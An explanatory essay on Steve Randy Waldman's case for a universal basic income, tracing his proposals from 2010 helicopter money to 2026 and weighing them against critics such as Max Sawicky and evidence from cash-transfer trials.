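# Steve Randy Waldman's case for a universal basic income and how to design it

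## The proposal and how it changed from 2010 onward

Steve Randy Waldman is a computer programmer who writes about economics on the blog Interfluidity. Since 2014 he has argued for a universal basic income in the United States. The idea grew out of his earlier, rather different scheme for central banks.

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular payment of the same amount to everyone in a political community, with no income test or work requirement. In *Perspectives on a Universal Basic Income*, the slides of a talk to a Silicon Valley cryptocurrency meetup, Waldman (2015) describes a check that everybody gets "just for breathing". He also distinguishes a UBI from two related ideas that people often confuse with it.

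Under a negative income tax, the tax office pays people with low incomes, and the payment shrinks as they earn more. In principle, this can leave people with exactly the same income as a UBI. Suppose, for illustration, that a UBI pays $12,000 a year and a flat 30% tax on earnings helps fund it. Someone who earns $20,000 receives $12,000, pays $6,000 in tax and ends up $6,000 ahead. A negative income tax that starts at $12,000 and takes back 30 cents for each dollar earned would send the same person one check for $6,000. Waldman grants the equivalence but objects to the versions that people actually propose, which typically withdraw the money much faster at low incomes. If the tax in the example took back 50 cents for each dollar earned, the check would fall to $2,000.

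A guaranteed minimum income with a top-up (Waldman calls it a "topoff") is cruder. The government sets an income floor and pays anyone below it the difference. With a floor of $12,000, a person who earns $5,000 gets $7,000 from the state, and a person who earns $10,000 gets $2,000. Both end up with $12,000, so the second person gains nothing by earning more. The effective marginal tax rate, the share of an extra dollar earned that goes to taxes and withdrawn benefits, is 100% for everyone below the floor.

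### Helicopter money in 2010

Waldman came to the idea of a basic income through monetary policy. In *Monetary policy for the 21st century* (Interfluidity, 2010), he starts by asking what kind of money buys the marginal unit of consumer goods, the purchase that determines whether prices rise. Before the 1980s, he argues, it was wages, so a central bank that wanted to restrain prices had to restrain total wages. Employers do not respond with small, even pay cuts for everyone, so the result was unemployment. In the calmer decades that followed, which economists call the Great Moderation, credit and gains on assets paid for the marginal purchase instead. Central banks could then steer spending by pushing asset prices and lending up or down, without a recession each time. Waldman thinks this was a terrible bargain because it relied on weak wage growth and rising household debt, and left behind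 a financial system he considers fragile and corrupt.

His alternative was helicopter money, which is newly created money that a central bank pays to the public, varying the amount to steady total spending. The Federal Reserve would deposit the same amount directly in every adult citizen's bank account, whatever their income, job or tax status. It would pay out quickly in a slump and slow the payments to almost nothing in a boom.

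The Fed cannot cut the transfers below zero, so if it has stopped them and inflation still threatens, it needs Congress to raise taxes. Waldman expected this to happen rarely, but only if the new cash replaced bank lending as the main source of growth in the money supply. The plan therefore included steep capital requirements for banks, and Waldman was happy for credit to become scarcer. Without those requirements, the Fed would be adding transfers on top of ordinary credit growth, and it would presumably have to cut them to zero much sooner.

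Equal payments are simple and look fair, but Waldman also had an economic reason for them. A flat payment is sure to reach people who are short of cash and will spend it, whereas much of an income tax cut ends up in savings. He also saw a rough justice in flat payments. Some fortunes made in a boom turn out to rest on illusions, and the people who made them usually keep the money. Flat payments in the bust that follows narrow the gap a little.

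The essay proposes an unusual way to account for the transfers. Currency counts as a liability of the central bank, which normally issues it in exchange for an asset, such as a government bond. If the bank gave currency away, it would take on a liability without gaining an asset, and its books would soon show it to be insolvent. Waldman would therefore record the transfers as purchases of "goodwill", an intangible asset that companies already use in their own accounts. He openly calls this a fudge, but argues that insolvency matters for an ordinary firm because it is a sign that the firm will one day fail to pay a bill, whereas a central bank that owes only its own notes can always pay. The goodwill entry would at least give the public a running total of what the bank had handed out.

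This defense depends on the assumption that the central bank pays no interest on reserves, the deposits that commercial banks hold with it. Waldman says it should not pay interest, but the Fed had been paying it since 2008. Paying interest gives the liability a running cost, so it is no longer a pure formality.

If people came to depend on large checks, too many might stop working, and the Fed would find it hard to cut the payments when the economy overheated. Waldman therefore proposed a variation in which the Fed gives everyone free lottery tickets. The total payout could be as large as before, but each person's chance of winning in a given month would be small, so nobody could count on winning. The Fed could also shrink a jackpot more easily than a check that people had come to expect. He added that rare large sums might do poor people more good than frequent small ones if, as one theory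 holds, each extra dollar is worth more to them as the sum grows.

The lottery is a clever way to keep people from relying on the money, as the 2010 scheme required, but it defeats the scheme's most attractive side effect. Just before introducing the lottery, Waldman had welcomed the prospect that workers with a supplementary income could be pickier about jobs and so gain bargaining power. Workers need an income they can rely on before they can turn down a bad job, and a lottery ticket doesn't provide one.

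Waldman did not use the term "basic income" in the essay, but a reader brought it up in the second comment below it. The left-wing writer Peter Frase set out that reading more fully in *The Basic Income and the Helicopter Drop* (Frase 2011). He called the scheme basic income by another name and thought it added a third position to the debate. Socialists wanted a high basic income and right-wing libertarians a low one, while Waldman's argument, from what Frase called the "technocratic liberal center", was for one that varies. Frase also noted that Congress would have to change the law, because the Fed may exchange money for assets but may not simply give it away.

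Frase conceded that a fluctuating payment differs significantly from a stable one, but he treated both as the same kind of policy. The difference seems bigger than that, because in a long boom the fluctuating payment could be close to zero for years, and it would be odd to call that an income. Frase also did not discuss the lottery, under which most people would get nothing in most months.

### The split in 2014

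At a conference in Toronto in April 2014, the economist Larry Summers spoke about secular stagnation, a shortage of total spending that persists even with interest rates at or near zero. Summers recommended public spending on infrastructure. Waldman responded on Interfluidity with *VC for the people*, which did not object to that spending but proposed another remedy, a "small but reliable annuity" for every citizen. The title refers to venture capital, since Waldman argued that ruling out destitution would let more people afford to start a business, study, raise a child or hold out for better work.

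In a note at the end of the essay, Waldman distinguished the annuity, which has to be reliable, from his own 2010 proposal for helicopter money. A central bank that pays out helicopter money has to be able to stop, so it should pay irregularly or by lottery to keep people from treating the money as permanent income. He wants people to depend on a UBI because its purpose is to change how they behave. They will not take more risks or bargain harder because of a payment that may vanish next quarter. Congress should set the level of a UBI, as it sets the minimum wage, while helicopter money should not have to wait for Congress.

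Summers had admitted to some confusion about how helicopter money differs from the government spending more while the central bank buys its bonds. A commenter who signed as JKH had said much the same in 2010, calling the scheme fiscal policy that merely passes through the central bank. Waldman agreed that the flows of money are the same. In 2014 he said the case for helicopter money is speed, since a central bank can react to a downturn far faster than a legislature can.

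In September 2014, Waldman published *Links*, an Interfluidity reading list on UBI that deliberately left out helicopter money proposals, although he liked them. He wrote that he had "blurred the distinction in the past" and would try not to in future. Another post that month defined a UBI more strictly, as periodic transfers of identical, fixed dollar amounts to all citizens.

Waldman still thought of a UBI as a macroeconomic tool. In the April essay he calls its level a policy instrument, and in the 2015 slides he suggests raising it to stimulate the economy whenever secular stagnation threatens. People could still mostly depend on the payment if the government only adjusted it upward. Congress would raise it now and then, and if spending became too strong, the central bank would restrain it with higher interest rates, as Waldman proposes in April 2014, so nobody's check would have to shrink.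 He rules out monthly or quarterly adjustments.

Inflation is a more awkward problem for reliability. Waldman says the payment need not rise with prices. At 3% inflation, a fixed sum loses about a quarter of its purchasing power in ten years, so recipients would depend on Congress to keep raising it.

### How much, and safe from whom

In his September 2014 Interfluidity posts, Waldman proposed a UBI of $500 to $1,000 a month, or $6,000 to $12,000 a year. He thought the payment should be large enough to matter but too small for most people to live on comfortably. He wanted it to let workers refuse a bad offer and keep looking, not to replace work. He shared his critic Max Sawicky's misgivings about selling a UBI as the road to a "post-work economy", since society still needs many people to do jobs they would rather not do. If robots make everyone rich enough, Waldman wrote, a UBI will be a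 fine way to spread the wealth and make paid work optional for more people, but the wealth has to come first.

Waldman was vague about who counts as "everyone". In 2010 he meant adult citizens, and in September 2014 all citizens. His 2015 slides leave open whether children, legal residents and felons would qualify. This greatly affects the size of the program. At $1,000 a month, a couple with two children would get $24,000 a year if only adults qualify and $48,000 if children do too.

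In the 2015 slides, Waldman was emphatic that a UBI should be "nonhypothecable", meaning that nobody could pledge future payments as collateral for a loan. He wanted courts to refuse to enforce such contracts and creditors to have no power to seize the payments to recover a debt.

The reason follows from the reliability he had insisted on since 2014. A monthly government payment, due for life, is about the best security a poor borrower could offer. A lender might offer $10,000 today in return for the next two years of a $1,000 monthly payment, and someone with an urgent bill might well accept. They would then have no basic income for two years, while the lender collected $24,000. Waldman argues that the state could not ignore the people left destitute, and would have to create new welfare programs for them on top of paying for the UBI.

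The rule has a drawback that the slides do not discuss. It also stops people from borrowing against the payment for good reasons, such as paying for a training course or buying equipment for a small business, which are the risks that "VC for the people" was supposed to encourage. But a protected income is most valuable to someone whose business has just failed and whose creditors are demanding payment. The tradeoff seems right for a payment meant to be the last thing a person can fall back on.

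### Since 2015

Waldman has continued to support a UBI, and the main change has been in how he would finance it. In September 2018 he wrote that he "enthusiastically" favored a UBI. The post, Interfluidity's *SWF+UBD*, was a long response to a plan by the policy writer Matt Bruenig. Bruenig wanted the federal government to build up a social wealth fund, a publicly owned pool of investments, give every adult citizen one share, and pay out about 4% of the fund's value each year as a dividend.

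Waldman calculated how large the fund would have to be for that dividend to match a UBI of $1,000 a month. Paying $12,000 a year to 250 million adults costs $3 trillion a year. For 4% of the fund to equal $3 trillion, the fund would have to hold $75 trillion, about 64% of all the assets of American households and nonprofits at the time. So a full UBI from this source was decades away at best. He treated the figure as a rough starting point, because a fund of that size would change what assets are worth.

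He also objected that dividends, even from a fund that large, fall when the economy does badly, which is when people most need the money. Bruenig proposed basing the payout on a five-year average. Waldman accepted that this would soften the problem but still thought a fixed payment from the Treasury would be better insurance. He supported the fund anyway, as an addition, noting that even $100 a month would mean a lot to the poorest Americans.

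Two years later he turned this into a general rule. In *Perspectives on Social Wealth Funds*, a talk for the Jain Family Institute's *Social Wealth Seminar*, Waldman (2020) argued that governments should define core social benefits and commit to them politically, however they raise the money. A fund can then pay for extras that vary from year to year, as Alaska's oil fund does. The rule covers social benefits in general, not only a UBI, but it recognizably draws the same distinction as in 2014, with the fund dividend in place of helicopter money.

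AI has not visibly changed Waldman's argument. In a 2026 post on Bluesky, Waldman wrote that the technology industry loves AI more for its potential to automate customers than for automating workers. Other Bluesky posts by Waldman discuss who will have the authority to vouch for what language models produce, and why wage labor no longer supports a middle-class life. Waldman does not propose a basic income as the answer in any of these posts.

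Waldman's most recent statement on a UBI is in a post about taxes, Interfluidity's *The $200,000 standard deduction* (May 2026). He proposed exempting the first $200,000 of a person's income from income tax and raising money from the broad public through consumption taxes instead. Such taxes fall hardest on people who spend most of what they earn. Waldman would soften them by lowering rates on essential goods and "partially rebating the tax via a UBI". With a 20% tax and a $3,000 rebate for each person, for instance, someone who spends $20,000 a year would pay a net $1,000, and someone who spends $100,000 would pay $17,000.

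This is a real change from 2018, when he had in mind a UBI financed largely by an income tax. The change may be larger than it looks, because the post gives no amount and a partial rebate could be far smaller than the $500 a month at the bottom of his 2014 range.

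## What a guaranteed payment would do for workers

In the 2015 slides, Waldman describes a UBI as primarily an insurance program, though people usually think of it as redistribution because everyone gets the same check while the rich pay far more of the tax that funds it. He argues that a UBI would be worth having even if everyone started with identical prospects, because nobody would know how their own life would turn out.

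### Insurance against a bad year

In a hypothetical country, everyone has an even chance each year of earning $20,000 or $80,000, so the average is $50,000. The government taxes all earnings at 20%, which raises an average of $10,000 a person, and pays everyone $10,000. Someone who has a bad year pays $4,000 in tax, receives $10,000 and ends up with $26,000. Someone who has a good year pays $16,000, receives $10,000 and ends up with $74,000. The average is still $50,000, but the gap between a good year and a bad one shrinks from $60,000 to $48,000.

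Waldman calls a basic income a fixed/floating swap, after a financial contract that trades a varying payment for a fixed one. Each person gives up part of an uncertain income in return for a share of national output. Output varies much less than one person's earnings, since good and bad luck largely cancel out across millions of people. The swap costs nothing on average, so anyone who dislikes risk should accept it.

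A UBI costs nothing only if people keep earning as much as before, but it cushions those who choose to earn less as well as those who have bad luck. National output also has to be steady, and Waldman assumes a central bank that keeps total spending on a stable path. In a deep recession most incomes fall together, so the tax raises less while the government still owes everyone $10,000.

People could do the same thing with savings. In the example, they would have to put aside $6,000 in every good year to have $26,000 in every bad one. That works if good and bad years alternate. But one person in 32 will have five bad years in a row, which takes $30,000 of savings, and someone whose bad run comes at the start of their career will have saved nothing. Borrowing doesn't solve this, because lenders limit how much they lend and charge more interest than safe savings earn. So everyone would need large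 savings to cover a run of bad luck that most will never have. A pool doesn't need these savings unless all its members have a bad run at once, because the members who are doing well cover those who aren't.

The argument is harder to make once people know something about their future earnings. Suppose half the population knows it will earn $80,000 every year and the other half knows it will earn $20,000. High earners would lose $6,000 a year by joining the pool, so they stay out if they have a choice. Each remaining member then pays $4,000 in tax and gets $4,000 back. Economists call this adverse selection. With a wider range of incomes, it happens in stages. People who expect to earn more than average leave, the average falls, and the next group is then above average.

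For his cryptocurrency audience, Waldman also considered whether a voluntary community could pay a basic income in its own digital tokens. He doubted it, because the community would have to tax members' tokens or dilute them by issuing more, and the most productive members could instead sell their work for ordinary money and keep it all. Without those members, he said, the scheme would be like a health insurance pool in which everybody is sick. A government can prevent them from opting out by taxing everyone, but a voluntary community cannot. He suggested that loyalty to the community might keep some of them. The software could also hold members' funds in escrow and confiscate them from anyone who worked "off the books", but that threat would deter the people the community most needs to attract.

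Compulsion stops people from leaving the pool, but the argument can then no longer appeal to everyone's self-interest. A successful surgeon of 45 has a fair idea of what she will earn, and the swap is a bad deal for her. Waldman replies that governments already decide which risks people should bear alone. For instance, they may let health insurers charge smokers more, but not people with a genetic risk of cancer. That is a reasonable moral position, and one could extend it to the risk of being born with the wrong talents or the wrong parents.

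### The power to refuse a job

In *The political economy of a universal basic income* (Interfluidity, September 2014), Waldman wrote that the main economic function of a UBI in the near term would be to give low-income workers more bargaining power. Since the early 1970s, the productivity of American workers has grown faster than the median worker's wages. He thinks the gap is largely due to workers losing bargaining power through globalization, the threat of automation and the decline of unions, rather than becoming less able or willing to work. He doesn't want to undo globalization or automation, since both can make the country richer, so he looks for another way to give workers bargaining power.

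A worker who refuses a bad offer achieves little if someone with the same skills accepts it, so many workers have to become choosier at the same time. Waldman argues that a UBI would make them choosier by raising everyone's reservation wage, the lowest pay at which a person will accept a given job.

The 2015 slides show the consequences in a series of supply-and-demand diagrams, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose 100 people in a town work for $15 an hour. After the UBI arrives, employers have to offer $2 an hour more to attract any given number of workers. They don't want to hire 100 people at $17, so the market settles at, say, $16 an hour with 90 people working. Then demand for labor rises, and employers will pay $2 an hour more for any given number of workers. Employment returns to 100, and pay reaches $17.

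The UBI causes the first change if Waldman is right about reservation wages. The second also depends on demand for labor, which Waldman says is "largely a public policy choice" because governments and central banks can raise spending when they want to. He thinks a UBI might also raise demand directly. If demand doesn't rise, his diagram shows higher pay but fewer jobs. If it does, prices may rise too, and $17 would then buy less.

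It is also unclear whether a flat payment would raise reservation wages. People keep the $1,000 a month whether or not they take a job, so a job at $15 an hour still leaves them $15 an hour better off. In *Basic Income and the Labour Market* (2023), David Green, an economist who served on British Columbia's expert panel on basic income, uses a standard model in which workers and employers meet at random and split the gains from working together. He finds that replacing existing welfare with a payment that shrinks as earnings rise could lower the lowest wages, because workers would keep part of the payment when they took a job and employers could capture some of that by offering less. A flat payment that workers keep in full drops out of Green's wage equation, so it would not change wages except through the tax that funds it.

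Waldman's argument still stands because the model treats an extra dollar as equally valuable to everyone. Someone with an empty bank account can't wait another month for a better job offer, but might be able to with $1,000 coming in. This is Waldman's point when he writes that people whose alternative is starvation negotiate from a very weak position. But the effect should then be strong for people with no savings and weak for those who already have enough money to wait. It should also be weaker wherever a UBI replaces benefits that people lose when they take a job, since those benefits already make it easier to turn down an offer.

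Green calls the evidence mixed. One study found that workers' pay rises considerably when other local industries have better jobs for them, while another found that changes in Austrian unemployment benefits had no effect on wages. He suspects that a payment near the poverty line wouldn't let workers credibly threaten to quit. That doubt also applies to Waldman's payment, which is deliberately modest.

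Waldman compares a UBI with unions and minimum wages, which he describes as labor cartels. Union members agree to turn down work below a certain rate, and a minimum wage law requires everyone to turn it down. This makes refusal effective, but it also rules out jobs that pay badly but are attractive for other reasons. With a UBI, people can decide for themselves which jobs to refuse, so someone might turn down $15 an hour in a warehouse and accept $12 to learn cabinetmaking.

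The same freedom lets workers undercut one another, and Waldman grants that they would "remain atomized". He supports unions and calls a UBI inferior to them in some respects, but mainly thinks a UBI is more achievable. Denis Drew, a commenter on the 2014 post, objected that unions also pay for political campaigns and lobbying, which a monthly check does not. Green adds that improving a workplace usually takes many employees acting together. In his model, an employer cleans up an unpleasant job if doing so costs less than the extra pay workers want for putting up with it, and a basic income doesn't change that comparison. A UBI seems more likely to help someone leave a bad job than to improve the job for the next worker.

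### Whether extra effort pays as before

In the April 2014 Interfluidity essay, Waldman wrote that a UBI "carries no disincentive to earn". In the 2015 slides, he says that reducing incentives to work is much of the point. The two statements refer to different incentives. The payment doesn't shrink as people earn more, so an extra hour at $15 still brings in $15. But people who already have $1,000 a month need that $15 less. In economists' terms, a UBI by itself has an income effect, which is a response to having more money, but no substitution effect, which is a response to a change in the reward for an extra hour of work.

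In the slides, Waldman says that employers would have to pay a fixed amount more to get people to work for them, but that motivating extra effort after that would be no harder than before. He also says that workers would keep the whole raise, with none of it going to the government.

That is true only if one ignores taxes, and Waldman assumes in the same slides that higher taxes would pay for part of the UBI. Under the 20% tax in the insurance example, an employer has to pay an extra $125 to leave a worker $100 better off. Neil Wilson, a commenter on the April essay, thought that tax rates would need to be about 50%, in which case the employer would have to pay an extra $200. The consumption taxes that Waldman came to favor by 2026 don't avoid this, because they reduce what the worker's extra pay can buy.

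Waldman accepts the tradeoff later in the same talk. He says a UBI funded by taxing all of production would be "perfectly destructive" of private incentives to produce, so choosing the level of a UBI means weighing incentives against social cohesion. His claim that extra effort would pay as before accounts for the UBI check but not the taxes that fund it. The claim could still hold for low-paid workers if the new taxes fell only on high incomes or on land, and some people who now lose means-tested benefits as they earn more might keep more of each extra dollar.

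### Venture capital for ordinary people

"VC for the people" is about a different freedom, the freedom to choose one's work. Waldman starts from Summers's remark that economists should rethink the tradeoff between labor and leisure, because almost nobody wants a life of pure leisure. People with money tend to use it to do work they choose, such as writing a novel, starting a business or helping raise a grandchild, while people without money take whatever pays the bills.

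He combines this with research by Ramana Nanda that he had heard about at the same conference. Nanda had found that the companies venture capitalists fund at the height of a bubble are riskier investments than others, but not worse ones. More of them fail, and more succeed spectacularly. Waldman concludes that society can gain when investors are less careful than their own interests would suggest. He applies the same idea to ordinary people, arguing that more of them will try things that might fail if the government absorbs some of the cost of failure.

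In the slides, Waldman lists activities that venture capital can't fund, such as caring for a parent, making music, doing research outside a university, or working on a business idea that is too rough to show investors. Some are too small for a fund to invest in, and others create value that nobody can charge for. Today, most people who can afford to do these things have savings or family support, and Waldman sees no reason to think they are more able than everyone else.

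The argument depends on that last premise, which Nicholas Weininger attacked in a comment under the essay. He called the essay "a nice story" and asked for data. He argued that if most people with promising but risky projects already have a financial cushion, giving everyone one will not produce many more projects. Another commenter, JCD, replied that risky work is bound to leave some capable people broke. A third, stone, pointed to research on a Cherokee community that distributed its casino's profits, paying each member about $9,000 a year by 2006. Delinquency had fallen there, but stone admitted that this is not the same as innovation.

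### A trial of $1,000 a month

The best American data came later, from a trial run with the research organization OpenResearch. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) reports the trial's effects on work. The trial enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, with household incomes of no more than three times the federal poverty level. The researchers randomly chose 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month, with no conditions, for three years from November 2020. The other 2,000, the control group, received $50 a month. The larger payment matched the top of Waldman's range and raised the average recipient's household income by about 40%.

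The recipients' hours fell by about 1.3 a week, compared with an average of 30 in the control group, and the share with a job fell by 4.1 percentage points. Their partners reduced their work by about as much. For every dollar of transfers, the household's other income fell by about 28 cents. No tax on the participants funded the transfers, so these changes are close to a pure income effect. A tax-funded UBI would add the effect of the tax.

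Waldman expects some people to work less, so the drop in work doesn't by itself count against his case. It is more of a problem that participants spent most of the extra time on leisure, and the researchers could rule out even small changes in the time spent on childcare or self-improvement.

The evidence on job search partly fits the bargaining argument. Recipients' average spell out of work lasted 8.6 months, compared with 7.8 in the control group, as one would expect if they were holding out for better jobs. They were more likely to have applied for a job recently but sent fewer applications, though the difference in the number of applications could be due to chance. They may have been choosier or just less energetic. But when the researchers asked about pay, benefits, training, stability and daily life at work, they found no overall improvement in job quality. Recipients' hourly wages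 were 13 cents lower on average, and the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 58 cents.

The results for risk-taking support Waldman's case slightly more. Recipients became more willing to take financial risks and more interested in starting a business. They were not significantly more likely to start one, though the data don't rule out an increase of up to 2.5 percentage points. The estimated effect grew over time and narrowly missed statistical significance in the third year. The new businesses were small, such as printing T-shirts or putting a vending machine in an apartment block. The payments had no significant effect on education overall.

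Weininger's doubt looks justified so far, at least for payments that last three years. The recipients knew when the money would stop, but Waldman's argument depends on a payment that would still arrive if a slow project failed in its sixth year. A lifelong payment might encourage more risk-taking, though it might also lead people to cut their hours more.

Results also differ between countries. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2026) studied a German trial that paid €1,200 a month for three years. It found no effect on whether people had a job or how often they changed jobs, and a small increase in training or education.

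Neither trial can show what would happen to wages across a whole labor market. The American trial spread 1,000 recipients across 19 counties that included the Dallas and Chicago areas. If one of them turned down a job at $15 an hour, the employer could hire somebody else and had no reason to raise the offer. Waldman himself says refusals only matter when similar workers also refuse. So the flat wages in the trial don't refute his claim about the market as a whole, and Vivalt and colleagues say effects on that scale need further research. The results do count against his more modest suggestion that a worker with a basic income could turn down a bad deal and find a better one.

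The closest thing to a market-wide test took place in the 1970s in Dauphin, a small town in Manitoba, where every resident was eligible for a guaranteed income for three years. Calnitsky and Latner (2014), in *Basic Income in a Small Town*, write that no rich country had tested one on an entire town before or since. According to *Debating Basic Income* (2017), labor force participation in Dauphin fell by 11 percentage points. That is far more than in the OpenResearch trial. Calnitsky (2020) analyzed an old survey of local employers on wages, applications and hiring. He found evidence for the view that a guaranteed income pushes wages up and against the view that it lets employers pay less.

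This is the best evidence for Waldman's bargaining argument, but it comes from one town, and the payment shrank as people earned more. It also fits only the first of his two steps, in which pay rises and fewer people work. The experiment did not test the second, in which stronger demand brings those people back to work at the higher wage.

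## Why everyone should get the same payment

Waldman wants a check that stays the same however much people earn, unlike the guaranteed income in Dauphin, which shrank as recipients earned more. The obvious objection is that this sends money to people who don't need it. Waldman says a means test, which reduces or ends a benefit as the recipient's income rises, only appears to help the same poor people for less money.

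### The tax inside a means test

Suppose the government pays $6,000 a year to anyone with no earnings and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar they earn. Someone who earns $4,000 loses $2,000 of the benefit and ends up with $8,000. The benefit runs out when earnings reach $12,000.

The government could get the same result by paying $6,000 to everyone and taxing the first $12,000 of earnings at 50%. The person who earns $4,000 would receive $6,000, pay $2,000 in tax and again end up with $8,000. Anyone who earns $12,000 or more would pay $6,000 in tax and get $6,000 back.

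In the 2015 slides, Waldman argues that any means-tested program amounts to a universal program plus a way of paying for it. The financing then looks terrible, because someone who earns $12,000 pays $6,000 in tax, or half their income, while someone who earns $200,000 pays the same $6,000, or 3%. Few politicians would propose such a tax openly.

Waldman would rather pay everyone and raise the money from general taxation. Suppose four people earn $0, $12,000, $48,000 and $140,000. The means-tested benefit pays $6,000 to the person with no earnings, and a 3% tax on all earnings would cover it. Paying $6,000 to all four costs $24,000 and needs a 12% tax. The table shows what each person gains or loses after tax.

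| Earnings | Means-tested benefit, 3% tax | Universal payment, 12% tax |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | +$6,000 | +$6,000 |
| $12,000 | −$360 | +$4,560 |
| $48,000 | −$1,440 | +$240 |
| $140,000 | −$4,200 | −$10,800 |

The poorest person does equally well either way. The person on $12,000 is $4,920 better off with the universal payment, and the person on $140,000 is $6,600 worse off.

That is a real difference, so Waldman overstates his case when he calls the extra cost of a universal program illusory. The cost is illusory if the government merely relabels the means test as a tax. As Econlib's *The Hardest Problem in Public Policy* points out, relabeling can change gross taxes enormously while leaving everyone's net benefits the same. But Waldman also wants to change who pays, which would affect the net benefit of the person on $140,000. In Interfluidity's *Universalism and means-testing*, from September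 2020, he argued more carefully that a means-tested program may be progressive compared with no program at all, but is regressive compared with a universal one funded from the general budget.

The two programs also differ in how much people lose from each extra dollar they earn. With the means test, someone who earns less than $12,000 loses 53 cents, and everyone else loses 3 cents. With the universal payment, everyone loses 12 cents. Low earners can lose even more when their family gets several benefits. If food aid and housing aid each fall by 30 cents for every extra dollar earned, and payroll tax takes another 8 cents, the family keeps 32 cents.

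A means test discourages work a lot for some people, while the tax that funds a universal payment discourages it a little for many. Matt Bruenig defends the broad, low tax in People's Policy Project's *The Problems with Means Testing Are Real* (2020). He imagines a $4,000 child allowance that shrinks by 5% of a family's income above $100,000. This works like an extra 5% tax on income between $100,000 and $180,000 that only families with children pay. If all families paid, he says, the rate could fall to perhaps 3%.

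Max Sawicky, a tax economist and long-time critic of Waldman, replied under the 2020 post that ordinary people don't work out their marginal tax rates but compare big changes, such as working full-time or half-time. But the means test affects those comparisons too. In the first example, someone who doubles their hours to earn $12,000 instead of $6,000 ends up only $3,000 better off.

### Having to prove that you are poor

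Waldman also argues in the slides that, to apply the test, the state must invent complicated, arbitrary procedures to separate the "worthy" from the "unworthy". In a 2014 post on Interfluidity, he complains of drug tests, intrusions on privacy and officials with too much discretion. Recipients then carry a stigma, because everyone knows the program is for people who have failed to support themselves. He points out that nobody calls a retiree a "taker" for drawing Social Security, since nearly every old person gets it.

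By 2020 Waldman was arguing that universalists also want a means test, but only one, the income tax. Everyone would get the benefit, and people who had a good year would pay it back in taxes. He thinks this spares people humiliation, because welfare applicants have to present themselves as charity cases, while someone with a large tax bill may be proud or furious but has no reason to be ashamed.

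A universal payment would also reach people faster. Someone who loses a job in March may have a tax return that shows a good income for the previous year, and proving that their income has fallen takes time. Waldman writes that in the meantime a child may skip meals or a family may lose its home. With a UBI the money is already arriving, and the government can check incomes later.

Paperwork keeps many people who qualify for benefits from getting them. Bruenig cites participation rates of 85% for food stamps, about 75% for childless adults on Medicaid (the health program for people with low incomes) and 78% for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which tops up low wages. The EITC figure could count against Waldman's plan, since the credit already works through the income tax, his preferred means test. But families have to file a return to claim the EITC, while Waldman would send the check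 first, so someone who failed to file would still have it.

Waldman's example of a universal payment was the $1,200 relief check of 2020, which he called almost universal and "almost universally received". Sawicky found this mystifying. Jacobin's *The Pandemic Has Totally Undermined Any Argument for Means-Tested Policies* (2020) notes that the checks were means-tested. They excluded high earners, undocumented immigrants and people in prison, and tens of millions of others got them very late or not at all. The magazine blames the process of verifying eligibility, so it treats these failures as support for universal payments. Some of them would presumably have happened with a universal payment too, since Sawicky points out that the United States has no complete list of its residents with their addresses and bank accounts, and a UBI would need one.

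Waldman also argues that people see a road as free to all and think of their taxes as separate, so a program that everyone uses brings people together even when some pay far more for it. He admits that unequal taxes also divide people, but he thinks they do less damage, since rich people still like the roads. Sawicky replied that this argument works better for public goods than for cash. Social Security seems to favor Waldman, since it is cash and carries no stigma. But its recipients also believe that they paid for it, a point Sawicky had been emphasizing since 2014.

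### The dispute with Sawicky

In September 2014 Sawicky wrote a series of blog posts against a UBI, and Waldman replied with "The political economy of a universal basic income". Sawicky had called the idea "sheer distraction" that "uses up scarce political oxygen". He wanted the left to defend and extend social insurance, the public programs that pool risks such as unemployment, illness and old age. Sawicky argued that people support these programs because the benefits depend on what each person has paid in, which most people consider fair.

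In *The liberal case against a Universal Basic Income*, remarks prepared for a panel, Sawicky said he did not expect a UBI to produce an army of "slackers and moochers". But he thought that full employment, a higher minimum wage, larger tax credits, stronger unions and pay for caregivers were all more plausible uses of political effort. In one of his September posts, excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* (2014), he recalled that George McGovern proposed a flat grant for everyone when he ran for president in 1972. McGovern won 17 electoral votes to Richard Nixon's 520.

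Waldman answered that Sawicky had misunderstood why programs survive. In his view, their survival depends only on how far their benefits reach people with political influence. He considered Medicare, the health program for older people, politically untouchable, even though the taxes workers pay for it bear little relation to what they later receive. Homeowners pay nothing in return for the mortgage interest deduction, and farmers get price supports without paying premiums. In 2008 the government protected bank deposits above the insured limit, although many banks had paid no premiums for most of the previous decade.

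These examples show that a program can last without a strict link between what people pay in and what they receive. But the public may still care whether recipients have earned their benefits, because farmers, homeowners and savers all look like people who have done something to deserve help.

The history of means-tested programs is similarly mixed. In 1996 Congress abolished Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main cash program for poor families, and replaced it with a smaller one. Waldman's theory explains that well, but Sawicky's 2021 *By All Means, Means Test* points out that Medicaid, food stamps and the EITC had all grown significantly over the previous 30 years. Slow Boring's *To means-test or not to means-test* adds that AFDC was unusually badly designed, because a mother who found a job lost a dollar of benefit for each dollar she earned. Universal programs aren't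 always safe either. Congress trimmed Social Security in Ronald Reagan's first term.

By 2021 Sawicky was claiming that means-tested benefits are easier to defend, because restricting them to poor people, and to some extent to workers, marks the recipients as deserving. In 2014, however, he had described the same sort of programs as under attack and "not a sea-worthy vessel". The earlier description has held up better. Bruenig notes that the federal government began letting states impose work requirements on Medicaid in 2018 and announced a tougher work rule for food stamps in 2019, which was still delayed in court when he wrote. In 2025 Congress voted for work requirements in Medicaid and stricter ones for food stamps.

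Still, the EITC is means-tested and goes only to people with earnings, and it grew while AFDC, which did not require work, disappeared. Sawicky's emphasis on deserving recipients explains that contrast better than Waldman's emphasis on the middle class. A UBI would do well on Waldman's criterion and badly on Sawicky's, so the examples of Medicare and food stamps can't settle its prospects.

In a second Equitable Growth excerpt, Sawicky also questioned Waldman's claim that a UBI could be a bridge to a more effective welfare state. He argued that the countries that do best against poverty rely on large social insurance programs, not UBIs.

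### The paradox of redistribution

For evidence, Waldman cited a 1998 paper by the Swedish social scientists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme, *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality*. The paradox is that a welfare state that aims its benefits at the poor may do less for them. Targeted benefits divide people just above the poverty line from those below it, so better-off workers side with the middle class against the program and the budget stays small. The poor get more from 30% of a budget of $400 per person, which is $120, than from 80% of a budget of $100 per person, which is $80.

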